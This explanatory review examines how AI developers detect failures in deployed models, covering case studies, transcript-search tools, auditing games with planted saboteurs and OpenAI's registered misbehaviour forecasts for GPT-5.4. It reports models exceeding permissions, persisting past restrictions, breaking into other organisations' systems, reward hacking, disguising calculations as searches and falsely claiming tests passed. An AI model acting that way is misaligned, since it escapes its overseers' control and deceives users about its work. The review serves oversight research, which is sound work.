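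It can be hard to establish who had foreseen a failure, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hadn't seen this behaviour before. But Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Around 2020, she and colleagues had debated the risks of Replika, an app whose users became attached to companions built on OpenAI's technology.

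Both may be telling the truth, because a company can lose track of what its staff once knew. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance in May 2025 but had not made it part of its launch checks, so by May at the latest this was also an untracked failure. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for it. A dated list of known concerns, including those without a metric, would help a company remember them and let others check its claim that a failure was a surprise.

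### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a failure that was probably unforeseen. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No evaluation showed a drop. After the launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to count "goblin" and "gremlin" too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

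Staff did not find the numbers especially alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, they and users noticed a larger rise, and this time staff checked which replies mentioned goblins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others. OpenAI found that the reward signal for this personality had favoured replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The mentions then spread to replies without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's output as training data.

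OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

No reasonable list of harms would have included goblins, and they hurt nobody. The case is useful because developers could unknowingly reward something harmful in the same way. Only the first discovery needed an observant person. Once the researcher had named the words, counting them every week would have taken almost no effort, and a threshold on the count might have revealed the spread before GPT-5.5 started training. A plan could require staff to add a metric for every new behaviour they investigate and keep it for a year, even if they conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

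### The long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported a more serious case. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During this limited and monitored use, it sometimes acted outside its permissions. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

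OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this failure. The company had built many of its controls to judge one action at a time, but a long series of actions can have an unacceptable result even if each action looks harmless.

The company paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. A new monitor reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the task until the user has looked at it.

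To test these safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks. The recreated situations are weaker evidence than the renewed use, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to those incidents. The renewed use tested the safeguards on new tasks, but for a short time and with few users.

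Whether this case counts as unanticipated depends on how precisely one describes the failure. OpenAI calls the failures "novel", but it had restricted what the model could reach, so somebody had considered that a model might exceed its permissions. In that broad sense, the failure was foreseen but not tracked in long tasks. The particular ways persistence led to it may well have been unforeseen. A fair test is whether anyone could have written a useful metric beforehand. This case partly meets that test, because a developer that builds a model to work for days can expect tests designed for shorter tasks to miss something.

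OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and this case supports that conclusion better than the GPT-4o case does. But a developer can commit in advance to the measures that limited the damage. A plan can specify how many people get access at first, who monitors them and who can withdraw access, without naming any specific failure.

Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. An internal team had noticed early signs in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

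### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

A developer may have a metric for the right problem and still miss it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some of Claude's answers had got worse since August. The causes were in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic the wrong way. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
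- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put stray text into replies, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs into machine instructions), which sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding it.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the spike to a change made that day because they had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers'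 access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. An invented example shows why a small share of bad answers is hard to detect in an average. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. In a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by 0.4 points. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which is easy to see. Scoring the 80 or so misrouted requests separately would also reveal the smaller fault, but someone would have to think of sorting the results by server.

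Anthropic had foreseen that infrastructure changes might make answers worse. It required equivalent answers from every type of hardware, ran benchmarks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the faults because they did not measure the problem well enough or in the right place, so the faults are closest to untracked failures. Most of Anthropic's remedies were improvements to its fixed checks: more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve real users, and a test for unexpected characters. It also concluded that it needed continuous reports from users, whose earlier reports had helped it isolate the faults.

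### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes, each of which fits a different kind of missed failure.

| Change | In force | Evidence from the checks | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Overruled warning |
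| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March–10 April | No sign of the bug in reviews, automated tests or staff use | Unforeseen failure |
| Word limits on replies | 16–20 April | No decline before release, then a 3% drop on one test in a broader set | Untracked failure |

Anthropic knew the first change had a downside and accepted it to spare users long waits. That was an ordinary product decision, so "overruled warning" is a slightly loose description. Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. They soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Trying the new default on some users first probably would have helped, though more measurement of the model might not have.

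The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it delete reasoning on every turn after that, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, which would expose them to many kinds of faults without anyone having to list them.

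The word limits are the clearest case for a longer fixed list. Anthropic had tested them for several weeks without finding a decline, then found one when it ran more evaluations and removed the limits line by line. It has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

### What gets written up

In most of these cases, users or staff noticed something wrong before the developer found the cause. Companies also tend to explain failures that customers are already discussing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints about Claude nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. If the decline had been too gradual for anyone to complain about, probably neither Nolan's article nor Anthropic's explanation would have been published.

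Public databases of AI incidents have a similar bias. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a harm to enter one. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and count it as within its scope. If a dramatic failure had a 90% chance of meeting each condition and a slow, diffuse one had a 50% chance, the database would include 53% of the dramatic failures but fewer than 2% of the slow ones.

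One company's disclosure can also greatly increase the number of recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together cover an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of that increase must come from a few entries that summarise many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies that invest more in detection find more violations. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have published these accounts partly because they look harder for failures than other companies do, and their failures may not be typical.

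Bajaj (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026) tried to count how often monitoring fails, and classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that no monitor or evaluation flagged them. Bajaj also separates failures that no available measure could have revealed from those that a known but unused monitor would have caught. In several categories, Bajaj places most failures in the second group, which agrees with the cases above, where untracked failures are common. But the sample can include only silent failures that eventually came to light, and it is easy to think of a monitor that would have caught a failure once people know what went wrong.

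Problems that fixed metrics catch attract much less attention than the ones they miss. The GPT-5 system card reports that the main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged it to be of low severity, and the company released the model with a promise to improve both. Fixed metrics had found both regressions before launch, but the results appear among many others in a long technical document. A developer that fixes such a problem before release has even less reason to write about it. Without a count of these cases, nobody can calculate what share of failures fixed metrics miss.

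A developer also has a reason to call a failure unforeseen, since that is less embarrassing than admitting that it knew about the problem and had no test for it, or that its testers objected. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch is credible on the main point because OpenAI admitted the more embarrassing version and reporters found employees who confirmed it. OpenAI's description of the long-running model's failures as novel has no such support. Until someone compares that description with what staff had written down beforehand, it is weaker evidence that a fixed plan could not have covered those failures.

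## Open-ended search: looking for behaviour without a list

In open-ended search, staff or software look through deployment data for problems without a list of what to find. This makes discovering problems depend less on luck. OpenAI, for example, traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins because a researcher had happened to notice a few mentions.

Drift detection can resemble open-ended search but serves a different purpose. Software compares recent data with earlier data and reports a change in a quantity that staff chose beforehand, such as average reply length. For the chat assistant, it might show that replies grew 20% longer in March, but not that the extra text contains bad legal advice. It would also miss any fault that has been equally common since launch, because nothing has changed. Some detectors compare whole texts, converted into numbers that represent their meaning, and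 can detect a shift that nobody specified in advance. Somebody still has to read the conversations to learn what shifted and whether it matters. Rao and colleagues give tracking "unforeseen outputs and drift" as one reason for monitoring, but a developer that has only a drift detector has addressed only drift.

### Reports from users and tests by experts

User reports, which staff can follow up in the logs, are the simplest form of search. To estimate how many faults the reports miss, staff can grade a random sample of conversations and check how many of the bad ones users had reported. If they find 200 replies with made-up facts and users had reported three of them, the reporting rate is 1.5%. This method works only for faults that staff can recognise. The reporting rate also varies by fault, and is low for flattery because few people complain about it.

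Experts can find problems that most users can't. In hands-on testing, they talk to the system without a script, follow up anything that seems odd and write down what they find, as OpenAI's staff did in their vibe checks. A pharmacist testing the assistant would spot a dangerous dose that a patient might accept. But experts have time for only a limited number of conversations, and nobody can tell from their notes what they overlooked. To measure what experts miss, somebody else has to plant a fault and see whether they find it.

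### Grouping conversations by topic: Clio

Anthropic built Clio to get an overview of millions of conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups the summaries whose numbers are close.
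3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Software and a model arrange the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings.
5. Analysts browse the result. They can colour the groups by another attribute, such as the share of requests Claude refused, and look more closely at anything odd.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

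Clio lets analysts see patterns that no single conversation would reveal. For example, they found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections, because staff doubted they had thought of every risk. Most of the election activity it removed was general campaigning, which its rules already banned. The published cases are therefore better evidence that Clio finds new examples of known misuse than that it finds new kinds of harm.

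Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its fixed checks, the safety classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Staff compared the classifiers' verdicts with another model's rating of how concerning each group of conversations was. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A developer could test any grader in its monitoring plan this way.

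To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence of accuracy on common topics but not on small groups. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

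The first step also limits what analysts can find. If the summaries recorded what users asked for, GPT-4o's flattery would have been scattered across groups about cooking, programming and relationships. An analyst could instead have the model summarise how the assistant responds to users' opinions, but would probably do so only after thinking to look for flattery.

### Asking a language model to read transcripts

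A developer can also have a model read a sample of conversations with a broad question, such as whether the assistant did anything its developer would not want. *TraceDance* (2026) describes such a search of 20,000 AI agent sessions, half in Claude Code and half in another program, OpenClaw. One model listed possible misbehaviour in each session with the evidence for it, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings. People then selected the groups that recurred and that they could locate from recorded events. The resulting catalogue had 28 kinds of behaviour, such as claiming that code had passed a test the agent never ran. A developer could add these to the fixed part of its plan. However, this procedure will miss a serious failure that happened only once, because it keeps only recurring behaviour.

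*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes an open-ended search that borrows a method from social science, in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of starting with them. The resulting categories covered most of the failures on lists that people had drawn up independently, and included others that those lists lacked. The search and the people each missed some failures, which is a reason to use both.

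A model may also report problems it learned about in training rather than problems in the data. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) tested this by asking a model about English usage with and without access to a collection of texts. The model's hypotheses were largely things it already knew. For example, it stated without the texts that "utterly" tends to accompany negative words, and the texts let it add that 80% of the 67 accompanying words it classified were negative or expressed a lack. A model that reads the assistant's conversations might similarly report flattery and made-up facts, which people often write about, and overlook a less familiar problem such as mentions of goblins.

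Anthropic goes beyond sampling by having Claude assess each conversation right after replying, which takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against the classifier's labels, so a harm that both models overlook does not count as a miss. The method looks for misuse by users, but a monitoring plan also has to cover the assistant's own faults.

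A search can miss an incident because it leaves out the data that contains it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, they discovered a set that their automated search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

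Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which a person would have needed about 77 working years to review at one minute each. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These transcripts came from tests and training rather than from users. Staff also knew by then what they were looking for, which makes a search easier.

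### Translating internal activity into text

Another kind of tool starts from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the tool turns them into sentences:

1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of that model turns the activation into a text explanation.
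3. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone.
4. Training rewards the copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

The explanations can be wrong. In one case, the tool reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score doesn't penalize invented details, so an explanation that contains them can still score well. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also used independent methods to check their case studies in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised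 Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on questions with known answers, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. In one test, they gave the model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out from the tool's explanation whether the square had misled the model.

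Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Scores on two other tests, one about mathematics and one about the period a book was written in, fell with longer training even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer therefore can't use the reconstruction score to judge how much the tool misses. Rewarding true statements near the end of training made the explanations considerably more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

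Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it has become more urgent for developers to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading transcripts may reveal less. But the activation-to-text tool is error-prone and takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads. For now, it seems more useful for explaining a suspicious conversation than for finding one among millions.

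### Tests with planted behaviours

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and others try to find it. Planting the fault helps because the right answer is then known.

In a 2025 game, researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rated it, whether or not it did what people wanted, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. People also can't play again once they know the answer, which is one reason Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives for using AI agents as players.

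Two tests from 2026 used more models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. They ran an agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

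| Test | Searchers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 game, one hidden objective | Four teams of people | Three teams |
| Same game, Anthropic's agents | One agent; many agents with pooled findings | 13%; 42% |
| Same game without training data | Agent with the activation-to-text tool; without it | 12–15%; under 3% |
| Ten planted behaviours | Agent, with a person reviewing its transcripts | Seven found |
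| Five models, three of them saboteurs | Researcher with an agent; agent alone | All five classified correctly; one saboteur found |
| 56 models, 14 behaviours | Agent with chat only; with the best extra tool | 35.5%; 58.0% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the rules differ. In AuditBench, the agent could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Even a successful run could leave a safety team with nine false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training method to 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which method best resembles how faults arise by accident.

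More information sometimes made the agent less accurate. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations from another testing program, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less. In another case, the summaries explicitly described a model that grew peppier as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

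The saboteur test shows why people should read individual transcripts. The agent usually recognised sabotage in single conversations, but for two of the three saboteurs this evidence did not appear in its averages or its summary report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour. Random guessing would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time. These saboteurs had not learned to hide, which made the test easy, but a monitoring plan that requires only average scores could still miss what this researcher saw.

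All these tests involve faults that somebody imagined, and most of the searchers questioned a model rather than looking through its users' conversations. A developer could run a test closer to its own situation. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* proposes planting artificial patterns in a collection of texts, and the same would work with logs. Suppose that each quarter an outside group invents ten faults, writes 100 fictional conversations showing each fault, and adds them to a copy of the assistant's logs. If the safety team finds six of the ten faults, its success rate on faults of this kind and frequency is 60%. The developer could commit in advance to running the test and publishing the result, which would let outsiders check an open-ended search without deciding what it should look for.

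### False leads, patterns in noise and privacy

Even an accurate search produces many false leads when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a method with the rates reported by Zhang and colleagues is applied to a million conversations. It flags 780 harmful conversations and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only 7% of the flags are correct. One person spending five minutes on each flag would need about 22 weeks of full-time work to review them all.

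Asking a second model to check the leads may not help much. *Taxi* (2026) describes agents that investigated possible security flaws in software. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one classed the possible flaw as a vulnerability and the other as a false alarm. Different models also made some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Unusualness was a useful guide to which runs to read, though an unusual run was not necessarily a failure.

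Analysts can also see patterns in noise. Browsing 5,000 groups of conversations coloured by ten attributes makes 50,000 comparisons, of which about 50 would look like one-in-a-thousand oddities by chance. The vaccine scans correct for every comparison, but an analyst browsing a map doesn't count them. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system of agents that check hypotheses about other agents' work, has a rule against generalizing from fewer than 20 runs. This helps, but if half of all runs contain some feature, a random 20 will include 15 or more with it about 2% of the time. An agent that checked 100 such features would find about two false patterns, so discoveries need to be confirmed on fresh data.

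Search also puts users' privacy at risk. In ordinary runs, Clio leaves private details out of its summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the final descriptions. A test on 5,000 conversations found no private information in those descriptions. But the minimum group size that protects users also hides rare behaviour. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the size limit and the final check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to individual accounts.

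The ordinary protections may also be weaker than they seem. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations, though the rate fell when Clio processed more conversations at once. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and reported that independent privacy auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker like theirs. Outside researchers could look for problems that a developer has overlooked or would rather not find, but each new group with access adds to the privacy risk.

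### Harms that no log shows

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in any one conversation. Someone who talks to the assistant for 20 minutes a day in January and three hours a day in June may never receive a reply that a grader would flag. A developer that samples only individual conversations will miss this, so it also needs to sample accounts and follow them for months, which means keeping more personal data. Even then, the developer can't tell from the logs whether the user has stopped seeing friends, or whether the user was lonely before the heavier use began.

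Interviews can cover what happens outside the product. In March 2026 Anthropic's Societal Impacts team published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. But participants chose to take part, and someone who gave up Claude after a bad experience would be less likely to answer.

The assistant can also harm people who never use it. If a landlord uses it to write an eviction letter that misstates the law, the landlord appears satisfied in the log, while the tenant may not know that AI was involved. Rao and colleagues limit their survey to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out society-wide indicators. To find such harms, a developer would have to look at other evidence, such as complaints to tenants' advice services, or repeatedly survey a random sample of the public, including non-users.

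## Forecasts registered before the results are seen: the GPT-5.4 study

In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, about testing a new model on real users' conversations instead of prompts written for a test. They described a behaviour in GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. A user could then think the answer came from a source when the model had calculated it. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

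The three researchers and eight colleagues (Williams et al.) then used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They registered the predictions and compared them with what happened after release. Unlike a clinical trial's registry entry, theirs gave the values they expected as well as what they would measure.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

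1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories and freeze the grader's instructions for each one. The share of new replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
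5. After release, they run the same graders and another open-ended search on real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 in January what a mortgage would cost each month. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 reply to the same message. If GPT-5.4 uses its browser to do the calculation and presents this as a search, the grader labels the reply calculator hacking. The third step is an open-ended search that adds newly discovered behaviours to the fixed list, so the developer can forecast their rates before anyone outside has used the model.

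To make forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 from December and January. They measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, one to three weeks after release. GPT-5 graded the conversations. Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, and for these GPT-5 also reads the model's private reasoning, which may show that a false claim is deception rather than error. The researchers warn that this will stop working if future models leave such evidence out of their reasoning or disguise it.

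Real conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. But the simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or how the conversation would develop. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

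The researchers registered three hypotheses. The primary one was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The second was that the forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from difficult prompts, which OpenAI selects because they made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies.

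These are eight of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
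| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The greatest success was correctly forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven too high, so someone using them to decide on a release would have been too optimistic more often than not.

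To compare forecasts, the researchers scored how surprising each one made the observed count. For rare behaviours, the difference between two scores is very close to

*q* ln(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*,

where *q* is the observed rate, *p* the simulation's forecast and *b* the rate assumed by the rival method. A positive result means the simulation did worse. For harassment, with rates per 100,000, this gives 63.4 × ln(56.0/36.5) + 36.5 − 56.0, or about +7.6.

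The registered test did not support the primary hypothesis (p ≈ 0.66). The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but the average difference slightly favoured that assumption.

Three categories dominate that average. The simulation lost 100 points on its forecast for presenting false information as true and 57 on calculator hacking, but gained 97 on misstated tool results. It lost only about 5 points on the other 17 categories combined. Because the result depends so heavily on three behaviours, the test also can't establish that the simulation is worse than assuming no change.

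The researchers point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They are right that large changes matter most for a release decision. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that much. In the other nine categories, the simulation beat the assumption in only three.

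Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it is more useful to know how often large predicted changes come true. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction for harassment, calculator hacking and presenting false information as true. Eight cases are too few to estimate the method's reliability, but they don't justify much confidence in any single forecast of a large increase or decrease.

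Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the study's forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87 without any simulation.

### The comparison with difficult prompts

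Nine content categories have estimates from difficult prompts, and the simulation scored better in six of them. The significance test assumes that, if neither method is really better, each category's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give an average difference at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one. The p-value is 24/512, or 0.047, and two more such combinations would have put it above 5%.

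The baseline that the simulation was compared with in this test was weak. To turn error rates on difficult prompts into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. None of those models had failed any extremism prompt, so the line for extremism was based on almost no information. It predicted a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing. For that category, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4. These two categories and sexual content account for 97% of the simulation's advantage over the baseline.

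The researchers compared how well each method predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three changes of model, there were 13 cases where a content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were again in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. The analyses for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, counting small changes as well, each method got seven of the nine directions right.

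Difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under pressure, and OpenAI continues to use them for that. But the simulation covers all 20 categories with one sample, so it doesn't need a new set of prompts for each behaviour.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The users' messages were then the ones they had really sent, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation or from chance.

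Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from what serves users, and they report having fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better. A new set of registered forecasts could test this.

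### How common a new behaviour could be without being noticed

The third hypothesis concerned behaviours outside the 20 categories. No search can show that such behaviours are entirely absent, so the researchers calculated how common one would have to be for their search to find it almost certainly. They made three choices in advance:

- The search needs at least ten cases of a new behaviour in the sample.
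- There are at most ten new kinds of behaviour.
- The total risk of missing any that is common enough is 5%, which allows 0.5% for each kind.

If a behaviour has prevalence θ, the expected number of cases in *N* replies is λ = *N*θ. The actual number varies by chance, and the probability of fewer than ten cases is very nearly

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!).

The probability of finding fewer than ten cases falls to 0.5% when λ, the average number of cases expected in the sample, is 20, so finding at least ten is almost certain. With 700,000 replies, the threshold is therefore one case in 35,000 replies, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

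The threshold depends heavily on the size of the sample and the quality of the search. A behaviour has to be ten times as common to produce 20 cases in a sample a tenth of the size. If the search finds only a random half of the cases, the sample must contain 40 for the search to find 20.

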